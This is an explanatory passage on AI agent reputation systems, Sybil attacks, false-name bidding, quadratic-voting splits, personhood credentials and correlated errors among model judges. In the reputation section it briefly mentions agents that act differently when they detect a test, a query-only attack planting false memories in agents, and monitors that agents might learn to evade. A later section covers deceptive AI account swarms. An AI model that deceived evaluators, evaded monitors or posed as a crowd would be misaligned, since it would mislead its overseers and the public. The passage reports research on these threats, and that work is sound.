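The worked example treats the gain from cheating as fixed, but customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. It describes an agent's standing with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level measures how good the agent's ratings are, and maturity measures how much evidence supports them, with recent evidence counting most. An agent with perfect scores from three customers has a high level and low maturity. Demand, written v, is the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. It rises with both numbers, and a high level attracts more business when more evidence supports it.

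In each period the agent can serve its customers and keep a share f of the volume as its fee. Or it can steal a share θ of the volume and continue from a worse position, after paying a reset cost r. A platform may also require a stake, which is money that the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats. Let the stake be a share s of the volume. The agent cheats if

(θ − s)v − r + dV(restart) > fv − k + dV(honest)

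Here k is the cost of providing good service and tying up the stake. V(restart) is the value of the agent's future business after cheating, and V(honest) is its value after honest work.

A better reputation discourages theft by making the agent's future honest business more valuable, but it also raises v and therefore the amount the agent can steal. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger in the limiting case where reputations barely change from one period to the next. Without a stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − d), that is, if the agent can steal more from one period's business than it would earn by collecting fees on the same volume forever.

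In the baseline, an agent can steal 70% of the volume or earn a 6% fee. If d is 0.95, the stream of fees is worth 120% of one period's volume, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. If d is 0.9, the fees are worth only 60%, less than the agent could steal. With a reset cost of 0.05, the agent then stays honest while its business is small but cheats once its volume passes about 45% of the maximum, even though a lost reputation never recovers in this limiting case. Buyers who choose the agent with the best record may therefore choose one that is about to cheat.

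The speed of AI agents may help reputation work. Gatta and colleagues note that d is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the next sale is nearer. Other things being equal, a busy agent therefore has more reason to protect its name.

In the model, a cheat that has to restart under a new name generally loses more than one that keeps its old name, because the old name still has a long record behind it. Forced restarts therefore deter cheating more, which seems to contradict the worry about whitewashing. But the cheat in the model can't choose whether to restart, whereas a real operator often can. It can keep the name if customers overlook one bad rating and abandon it if they don't.

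### What stakes add and what they cost

A stake directly reduces the profit from cheating. In the example with d at 0.9, if tying up money costs the agent 3% of the sum per period, a stake of 10% of volume makes honesty the better choice at every volume. An operator can keep spare names idle without depositing anything, but it still loses a stake each time it cheats.

But the agent could have used the deposited money elsewhere, which makes honest work less profitable. If each unit of stake costs the agent more than 1 − d per period, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. Within the model's assumptions, the increase is never enough to turn an honest agent into a cheat. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when holding the stake costs more than the honest fee, but they think such a stake could defeat its purpose.

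Stakes can also lower quality. An agent improves its service to attract more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so the improvement earns it less. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a platform should choose the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Their model assumes that every cheat loses its stake. If a platform caught only half the cheats, it would need to demand a stake about twice as large, and honest agents would bear the extra cost.

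### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

Dues, fees and stakes are all based on the assumption that reputation can work for AI agents if the incentives are right. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) reject that assumption for agents built on language models. They begin with eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to keep anyone trustworthy, and argue that people meet these conditions because their bodies persist, suffer and are hard to duplicate.

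| Condition | What it requires | How an AI agent can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings concern the party now on offer | The name stays while the software behind it changes |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions can change its conduct at once |
| Iteration | The same parties meet again | The operator replaces it between meetings |
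| Memory | Both the party and the community remember | The operator can wipe or edit its memory |
| Observability | Others can see or reliably report conduct | It behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | A bad rating leaves its weights unchanged |
| Costly identity | Starting afresh is expensive | A new instance takes seconds to start |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Each instance sees only its own conversation |

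Hu and colleagues trace these failures to four features of agents: interchangeable parts, a changeable persona, detachable memory and easy copying. The persona may drift unintentionally in long conversations, and outsiders may be able to corrupt the memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only queries.

People can use these features to launder reputations. An operator can abandon a damaged name, which is ordinary whitewashing, or keep a good name and quietly put a cheaper or more dishonest agent behind it. Somebody else can clone a trusted agent, modify the clone and profit from the resemblance, though this should fool only buyers who judge by resemblance rather than by name. Hu and colleagues also describe "speed washing", in which an agent builds a record within hours through many small sales and then exploits it in a single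 large one. This works on any platform that measures a newcomer's waiting period in sales rather than days.

The natural fallback is to punish whoever runs the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to become less effective as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may get the blame despite having little control. In the extreme case nobody is in charge, as when an abandoned agent keeps running on its own money.

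Hu and colleagues conclude that institutions should stop rating agents after the fact and constrain them in advance. They propose configuration binding, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's name to its current model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification in real time, and an automatic mechanism would restrict or stop the agent if it departed from that specification. They present this as a change of direction rather than a finished design, and leave open how large a configuration change should count and how monitors would keep up with agents that learn to evade them.

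Parts of the argument are too strong. Several of the eight conditions matter only for deterrence. A bad rating can help buyers avoid an agent that doesn't fear it, as long as the same software is still behind the name. Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation survives when pseudonyms are free but leaves newcomers worse off, yet Hu and colleagues cite them for the claim that it "collapses". Hu and colleagues also cite a theorem by Cheng and Friedman, which shows that no useful rating system can both treat all participants alike and resist fake ones. The theorem does not rule out a system that gives more weight to reviewers whom there is already reason to trust.

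### Rating the operator or the version

Companies, like agents, have no bodies, yet their reputations work tolerably well. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people, since shareholders can lose money and employees can lose their jobs. But an agent's reputation can rest on such people too. An operator remembers a bad month, wants customers next year and can change the agent's instructions in response to complaints. The operator therefore meets the conditions about memory and sanctions even if the agent does not.

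Rating operators also gives those who run many copies more to lose. Suppose an operator has 100 agents like the one in the worked example, and customers would permanently abandon all of them if one cheated. A single theft would have to bring in more than about 1,900 units to be worthwhile, compared with 20 for an agent on its own. The extra protection disappears if the operator cheats through all 100 agents at once, because it gains from 100 thefts but loses the same customers. Each theft then needs to yield only a little more than 20. Ratings of operators are therefore better at preventing isolated cheating than at preventing a planned exit, and they depend on checks that stop a banned operator from returning as a new company.

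If an operator runs many different agents, its rating is weak evidence about any one of them. Buyers could instead consult the record of a model version, which combines evidence from everyone who uses that version. That record would reveal a recurring fault sooner than any single customer could find it. It would be less informative about an agent with unusual instructions or tools, and it would not show whether the operator pays refunds.

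Configuration binding would make the record more precise by tying it to the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues offer it as part of a replacement for reputation, but an unchanged configuration with a history of good work has a reputation in the ordinary sense. Their case is therefore strongest against scores that stay with a name even when the system using it changes. Resetting the score after every change might persuade an honest operator to put off a security fix, because in the worked example the operator loses about 4.5 units from a reset followed by a five-period wait. A rule that reset the forecast of quality but kept the operator's record of honest dealing would avoid much of this loss.

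### Agent ratings on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It lets clients rate agents without anyone checking who runs them. Its first registries went live in January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and the reputation registry stores clients' scores. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains they studied (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

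Anyone can register an agent. The registration is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record. Hu and colleagues point out that the owner can also replace the agent's software and keep its scores. The only rule the reputation registry enforces against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or authorised operator cannot rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

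Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Names with no link to any description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings that cite neither a payment nor a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
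| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Owners could hold the roughly 44,000 names without a description in reserve until their age makes them look more trustworthy. So far there is little sign that they do. Owners who add a description after registering usually do so within a day, and Xiong and colleagues think that names still empty after that are unlikely to become active. But the registries were less than four months old at the time, which is a short period for detecting fraud that involves waiting.

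A single rating can change an agent's score drastically, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, yet one rating of about minus 155,000 would bring its average to zero. A cap of 100 on ratings would prevent this but not ordinary score inflation. Among agents that appear to be rated on a scale of 0 to 100, one extra top rating would lift the typical agent past a threshold of 90.

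The evidence of coordination is indirect. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. They excluded funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but unrelated customers of one service could still share a funder. The largest groups also rated long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels, which supports the suspicion of coordination. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Automated reviewing seems to be common, though its purpose is less clear.

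These markets were also tiny. On Base, the median agent for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, so manipulation could be profitable, but few operators would work hard to protect a reputation worth so little. Markets that handle larger sums might attract both better reviewers and more determined fraud. The figures don't measure how often operators whitewash. Researchers would have to link each new name to the badly rated one it replaced, and a careful operator would hide that link by using a fresh wallet with separate funding.

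Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task, and that the registry use medians or trimmed averages and limit each reviewer's influence. Proof of payment alone would not stop copies from praising one another, because an operator that owns both the buyer and the seller gets its money back and loses only the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting influence by funder or verified identity instead of by wallet, and making it cost more to change a score that controls more money. These measures would do more against copies, because the operator would have to find separate funding or put more of its own money at risk.

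A buyer can also limit its losses without knowing which ratings are genuine. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that software that bases payment decisions directly on a public score may put any amount at risk, because the score sets no limit on the payment. It proposes payment limits based on how much honest agents trust each part of a network. A cheat can add fake identities that vouch for one another to its own part, but this does not raise the total that honest agents are willing to risk there.

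## Rules that count participants: votes, bids and consensus

Elections, auctions and consensus protocols turn what participants submit directly into a decision that even the losers have to accept, whereas a shopper can ignore a suspicious rating. These systems therefore reward anyone who can pose as several participants. Doing so is called a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a psychiatric patient with multiple personalities.

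### Why a network cannot count strangers

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines networks in which strangers' computers store one another's files or check one another's work. Such networks keep several copies of everything in case one computer fails or returns false data. The extra copies give no protection if one owner holds them all under different names.

In his model, a computer can identify the others only through their messages, and no central authority vouches for anyone. The model otherwise favors the defender, because messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network or break its encryption. An attack that works in the model will therefore also work on a real network.

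A computer can test a new name directly by setting a task that one machine could not do for two names at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves that an attacker can still gain names in proportion to its resources. If the weakest honest member has a laptop and an attacker has a thousand times its computing power, the attacker can pass as a thousand members. All the names must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise an attacker with one laptop can solve the puzzle for one name after another and collect as many names as it likes. Tests of storage space can run continuously, which avoids this problem, but they use up most of the space that the network was meant to share.

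The alternative is to accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three names through the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. Timing matters here too, because if 300 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single laptop can present a different name to each group of three and get 100 names accepted.

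Without a central authority, a network can prevent Sybil attacks only if its members have nearly equal resources, all of them test every identity at the same time, and a newcomer needs endorsements from more members than are faulty. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. Equal resources look even less realistic with AI agents, since one company may run thousands of instances and a household one or two.

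Giving each agent its own cryptographic identity doesn't solve the problem either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) designs such identities and assumes an attacker who can register valid ones and fork models at negligible cost. Every name in the attacker's swarm would belong to a real agent. The proof leaves two possible solutions: an authority that certifies which participants are distinct, or a rule under which extra names bring no advantage.

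### False names in auctions

Some auctions sell several items at once because bidders want combinations, such as a take-off slot and the matching landing slot. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule allocates the items so that the winning bids add up to the highest possible total. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders get. A winner's own bid doesn't affect this price, so bidders do best by stating what the items are worth to them, provided each bids under only one name.

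Suppose X values two items together at 10, Y values them together at 9, and neither wants one without the other. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 9. Now suppose Y enters as two bidders, who each offer 9 for one item. Their bids total 18, so they win. Without the first bidder, X would have won both items, which it values at 10. With the first bidder present, the other bidders get a value of 9, so the first pays the difference of 1. The second pays 1 for the same reason. Y gets the pair for 2, although X valued it more, and the seller receives 2 instead of 9.

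*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analyses this trick as a restricted kind of collusion. It is easier than ordinary collusion because it takes only an extra email address, and there is no real partner who could demand a share of the profit or report the scheme to a regulator.

Splitting carries a risk, however, because Y's two bids overstate what the items are worth to it. The outcome depends on X:

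| X's value for the pair | Y's profit with one name | Y's profit with two names |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | −3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Y gains from splitting if X's value is below 13.5 but loses money if it is between 13.5 and 18. Y therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of rivals' bids, which an agent could learn to make by taking part in thousands of similar auctions.

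Bidders can also abandon a false name to avoid paying what it owes. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder offers $100 for items A and B together and another offers $40 for A. A third bidder wants only B, which she values at $20, and would lose if she bid honestly. She instead offers $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. Both names win, and the first owes $40 while the second owes nothing. She takes B for free and stops answering messages sent to the first name.

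Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction rule can both remove the incentive to use false names and always give the items to those who value them most. Suppose, for contradiction, that such a rule exists. Two small bidders each value a different item at 10, and a large bidder values the pair at 12. The small bidders should win, and neither can pay much more than 2, because each could have won by claiming a value just above 2. A single bidder who values each item at 10 must then pay no more than about 4 for both, or it would pose as the two small bidders. But at that price, a bidder who values each item at only 5 can also gain by lying. It can claim to value each at 10, win both for about 4 and make a profit of about 6, even though the large bidder values the pair more.

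Rules that resist false names therefore waste some of the available value. The simplest sells all the items as a single bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. This works well in the example with X and Y, where X gets the pair for 9. It works badly when ten people each want a different item, since one person gets all ten. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that with m items, no rule that resists false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the value that the best allocation would produce. For ten items that is 18%, compared with 10% for the single bundle. The result covers rules that involve no chance, treat all items alike and meet one further technical condition. It describes the worst case, which may be rare. Where items are substitutes, so that each extra one is worth less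 to a bidder who already has some, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is already safe from false names.

### Voting when a voter can have many names

Majority voting has no defence against a voter who uses many names. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the best possible rule for when anyone can freely create extra names and nobody should gain by voting more than once. With two options, an option wins outright only if every vote supports it. Otherwise a coin toss decides, even if 100 voters want A and one wants B. With more options, the rule first picks two at random, regardless of the votes, then decides between them in the same way.

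A better voting rule is possible if each name costs a little. Suppose a tie gives each option a 50% chance and every vote of lead adds one percentage point, so that a lead of 50 votes wins for certain. An extra name then raises the chance of winning by at most one percentage point, and nobody will buy one if it costs more than 1% of what winning is worth to them. As names get cheaper, each vote must add less to the chance of winning, so certainty requires a larger lead. If winning is worth $1,000 to an agent's operator and a name costs one cent, the required lead is 50,000 votes.

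Organisers can also check identities after the vote, and they need not check everyone. If A gets 1,000 votes and B gets 600, the organiser asks 601 of A's voters to prove who they are. If all 601 are different people, A deserves to win even if every other vote for A is fake. The organiser removes any voter who fails to respond and starts again with those who remain.

Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to extra names. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proposes that voters buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. The tenth vote costs 19, so only voters who care a great deal will buy it, and a mildly interested majority can lose to a minority with much at stake. But someone who buys one vote under each of ten names pays only 10 in total, and with enough names can buy any number of votes at 1 each.

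Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with tokens they own, have considered a version of this rule to restrain large holders. A wallet with 10,000 tokens would cast only 100 votes, the square root of its balance. Some designers hoped that transaction fees would deter holders from splitting their tokens among wallets. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that fees cannot do this. If A is the attacker's budget after fixed costs and c is the cost of each wallet, the best split yields

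A / (2√c) votes.

If each wallet costs 0.01 tokens, the attacker can use 10,000 tokens to get 50,000 votes instead of 100. At 1 token per wallet, the attacker still gets 5,000. Whatever the fee, doubling the budget doubles the votes, which the square root was supposed to prevent. A fee that rose with each extra wallet might work, but the organisation would have to know which wallets belonged to the same owner.

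Bennett and colleagues, who work at the payments company Circle, also replayed the ten latest completed votes at each of five large DAOs as if quadratic rules had applied. Splitting tokens across wallets multiplied an attacker's votes by 1,172 to 4,039. At Uniswap, a trading service, an attacker with about $75,000 could have captured a vote that the researchers value at $300 million. These figures come from calculations, not observed attacks, and assume that each honest member keeps all their tokens in one wallet. If everyone split their tokens equally well, votes would again be proportional to wealth.

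Quadratic rules may also make bribery cheaper. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that these rules give small accounts more weight per token, and the owners of small accounts may accept smaller bribes. The effect depends on whether the rule changes the cost of bribing each member, which varies between communities.

If an organiser can estimate the share of fake voters, requiring a supermajority offers some protection. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues that treats existing policy as a safe default and therefore considers fake voters most harmful when they force a change. If 20 of every 100 votes are fake and a change needs more than 60 votes, it can pass only with a majority of the 80 genuine votes. But if the fake voters oppose the change, it needs more than three-quarters of the genuine votes. When a third of all votes are fake, the same protection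 requires a threshold of more than two-thirds, which lets fake voters block a change that every genuine voter supports.

### Consensus protocols

The same fraction appears in consensus protocols. Protocols for networks with unpredictable delays, such as Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov's Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (1999), need at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate up to f that send contradictory messages or none at all.

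If f of a protocol's n members may be faulty and never answer, the protocol must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the missing members may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies come from faulty members. Any two groups of n − f members share at least n − 2f. To rule out contradictory decisions, at least one shared member must be honest, so n − 2f must be greater than f. Ten honest computers can therefore tolerate four faulty ones but not five. An operator who registers five copies of an agent as separate members could stall the protocol or cause honest members to record conflicting decisions.

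Bitcoin avoids counting names by using proof of work. Computers compete to solve a puzzle much like the one Douceur described, and the winner adds the next entry to the record. A participant's chance of winning depends on its share of the computing power, so dividing one machine among a thousand names doesn't improve its odds. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in 2022, influence depends on how much currency a participant has staked, which it can lose if it signs contradictory records. The safety threshold then applies to computing power or stake instead of names, and an agent gains neither by copying itself.

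This solution gives the wealthy more say. That may be tolerable for a payment record, but it would defeat the purpose of most elections. It also leaves the system open to takeover by anyone with enough money, as in DAOs that allot one vote per token. According to research that Bennett and colleagues cite, holders typically use only about 5% of tokens in a DAO vote, which makes a takeover cheaper. In November 2023 someone accumulated enough tokens to threaten the treasury of a DAO called Indexed Finance, and its members destroyed the treasury to keep it from the attacker.

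### Moltbook and the appearance of a crowd

Public debate has no official count, but people still judge how common an opinion is by how many others seem to hold it. In early 2026, Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, appeared to have an enormous number of participants. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, used the forum's exposed database and reports that its 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. There was no limit on how fast owners could register agents, and a short program could have added millions more.

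Some posts attributed to agents may also have come from people, who could post under an agent's name with a simple web request. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, could pose as any agent on the site and edit existing posts. The figures therefore show that a count of accounts may be poor evidence of who is behind them. They don't show how many of the registered agents were active, or that any owner was trying to deceive people.

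*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a January 2026 article in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, describes a form of deception in which groups of AI-run accounts keep their own personalities and memories while working towards a shared goal. Earlier bot networks were often detectable because they repeated the same text, but these accounts could vary their wording and adapt to replies. Readers might then mistake one operator's opinion for a widespread one. The article explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

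An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI accounts can take part in a debate unnoticed. Over several months ending in 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed relevant personal experience, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Forum members found out only when the moderators told them. The accounts argued one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether a crowd of AI accounts changes what people think others believe.

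Convincing personas also weaken a defence that Conitzer and Yokoo discuss, in which a social network's operator looks for clusters of accounts with few links to accounts it trusts. Fake accounts can easily befriend one another, but real users tend to reject requests from strangers. An agent that chats pleasantly with real users for months may acquire links to trusted accounts.

### Personhood credentials

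In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a way to count people online without identifying them. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct human being without revealing which one. The issuer, perhaps a government or a private foundation, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. The applicant's phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds a matching public entry to its list of valid holders.

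When the holder visits a website, the phone proves that its key matches some entry on the list without revealing which. It also calculates a pseudonym from the key and the website's name. The pseudonym stays the same on every visit to that site, so the site can enforce one vote per person and keep out anyone it has banned. Each site gets a different pseudonym, so two sites can't match their records and the issuer can't track the holder across sites. This resembles the once-only name that Friedman and Resnick proposed for online communities.

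A credential limits how many agents can count as participants. If Moltbook had allowed ten agents per credential, its 17,000 owners could have registered at most 170,000 agents. A credential doesn't prove that a person wrote a particular message, since the holder can let an agent use it.

India's Aadhaar programme has issued ID numbers to more than a billion people, after using fingerprints and iris scans to look for duplicates. But the number identifies its holder, so Aadhaar lacks the privacy that Adler and colleagues require. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, comes closer to meeting that requirement. It scans a person's irises and issues a credential that produces a different pseudonym for each service. World said in spring 2025 that it had verified about 12 million people, a tiny share of internet users.

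Many services rely on weaker evidence. Gitcoin, which distributes money to open-source software projects, used a tool called Passport that collects "stamps" from a user's other accounts, such as Twitter or GitHub. Gitcoin reports that Passport reduced suspicious activity by about 60%. But a stamp shows only that somebody controls an account, and one person can control several.

Stronger checks when credentials are issued cannot stop people from selling them or renting them out. In 2023 news reports described a trade in World credentials, with people in poorer countries accepting $30 or less for an iris scan. At $30 each, 10,000 extra voters would cost $300,000, which is far more than the price of 10,000 email addresses but affordable for a company or a government. Credentials that expire, or that require a fresh scan at each use, would make renting harder. They would also make honest use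 more tiresome and could give the issuer more chances to watch people.

Another objection is that credentials could exclude people. Around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank, and some people who have it will refuse to give an issuer their biometric data. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification usually requires somebody to check in person that each applicant has not already registered, which is expensive, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. If important services demand a credential, people who live far from an office or have lost their phone may be shut out.

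An issuer could also secretly create a million false people and control any vote that relied on its list, and the system's privacy would make the fraud hard to detect. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several competing issuers. But a person might then get a credential from each, so a site that accepted five issuers could face up to five accounts per person. For an online poll, that is still much better than unlimited accounts. A binding election needs a stricter limit, so public electoral rolls are likely to remain the better basis for elections.

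### Copies with interests of their own

Personhood credentials deliberately exclude AI agents from the count. This is easy to defend while agents only represent people, but it would be harder if some of them had experiences or interests that mattered morally. Nobody has established that any present system has such experiences or interests. Philosophers and economists have nevertheless asked what would happen to democracy and welfare if a system that had them could copy itself at will.

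If every mind had a vote, an agent could win elections by copying itself. A single voter that doubled its numbers every day would have more than a billion votes after 30 days, if it had enough hardware. Human parents also add voters, but their children take about 18 years to reach voting age and may vote differently from them, whereas a new copy starts with the original's opinions.

The economist Robin Hanson considers this problem in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of emulations, software copies of human brains. An emulation costs less to run at a slower speed, so a party could cheaply create many very slow voters just before polling day. One remedy he discusses is to weight votes by speed. Like proof of work, this makes influence depend on computing power, so richer voters count for more.

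Copies could instead share their original's vote. This removes the incentive to multiply, but it becomes hard to justify if the copies live apart for years and come to disagree. Identical twins each get a full vote, even though they begin as one embryo.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would separate the vote from other parts of legal status. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide as they find useful. Maritime law, for example, lets a court seize a ship without assuming that the ship is conscious. One of their examples is "sanctionability without suffrage", which would allow courts to penalise an AI system that had no vote. Agents could not then gain votes by copying themselves. But they treat personhood as a collective decision, and current voters would be making that decision for those without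 a vote. Human groups demanded the vote partly because they did not trust others to look after their interests.

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that societies may commit terrible wrongs if they deny full rights to AI systems that turn out to be persons, and may sacrifice real human interests for nothing if they grant those rights to systems that are not. Easy copying makes either mistake worse, because it would apply to every copy.

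Welfare support is harder to adapt than voting. A society can give two copies half a vote each, but if each copy needs a certain amount of computing to stay alive, half that amount will not keep either one running. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that copying could compress centuries of population growth into part of a human lifetime. Drawing on Hanson's earlier work on wages, they also argue that employers will keep adding copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, so competition will push pay down towards the cost of the hardware. Many minds may then depend on support to survive, while further copying creates new claims without limit. If a state guaranteed each mind one dollar a day and a population of 1,000 doubled every month, the bill would reach about $17 billion a day after two years.

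Hanson is less troubled by low wages. He thinks emulations could have lives worth living while earning barely enough to cover their running costs, since they need not suffer hunger or disease. That may answer the worry about how they would feel, but it does little to help a mind whose wage falls below its running cost, or people whose food and housing cost far more than a copy's electricity.

A state could require anyone who makes a copy to set aside money for its upkeep. Whoever decides to copy would then bear the cost, much as parents do for their children. But a fixed sum would eventually run out, and the rule would be hard to enforce if copies could move to a country without one.

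Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing resources between groups instead of individuals. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources, and giving those minds 99.99% while humans keep 0.01%. The third option produces almost as much total wellbeing as the second. They suggest it might also give ordinary people most of what they want, because digital minds could make the economy so rich that even a tiny share would be generous. A fixed share would keep humans from losing resources as they became outnumbered, provided the digital majority respected it. Among the digital minds, the lineage that copied itself fastest could still claim most of their share if they divided it equally per head.

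## Checks that depend on separate judgement

A panel can fail even when all its members are genuine and nobody votes twice, because they may all make the same mistake. Audits, juries, peer review and second signatures therefore depend on separate judgement. Competition between firms does too, since buyers can escape an overpriced seller only if a rival decides to charge less.

Suppose three reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each gets 10% of them wrong, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and exactly two are wrong on 2.7% (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are identical, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

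The Marquis de Condorcet published a general version of this argument in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the jury grows. Copies of a good model can easily be right more often than not without judging independently.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

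The correlation between two reviewers' errors, written r, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging the verdicts of n independent reviewers divides the random variation in the result by n. If every pair has correlation r, averaging divides it only by

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If n reviewers' judgements have an average correlation of r, the effective number of opinions is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). A hundred reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 100/60.4, or about 1.7 independent ones. A million would count as hardly any more, because the result can never exceed 1/r. Survey researchers have long used the same formula, since ten neighbours reveal less about a country than ten people from different towns.

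The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, which also depends on how good the members are and which mistakes they share.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model rarely behave identically, because most systems choose each word partly at random. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much a second review adds, using 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, and both reviews caught about half of those. Replacing one of the two with a review by another developer's model raised the total to 56.7%.

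This is weak evidence that using a different model helps. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability. Many of the same-model records also lack the original output. But *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) provides further support, reporting that adding copies of one model soon stopped improving a team's results and that mixed teams needed fewer agents to do equally well.

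### Models from different makers

Using models from several makers may not restore independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

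Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven makers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model. If the models had erred independently on questions of similar difficulty, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

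Some of those questions have no clearly correct answer, so the models may have understood the task differently from most people. That can't explain everything, because the nine models were worth only 2.0 votes on another test with more definite answers.

Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

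| Panel | Models | Error correlation | Effective opinions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of the stronger models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

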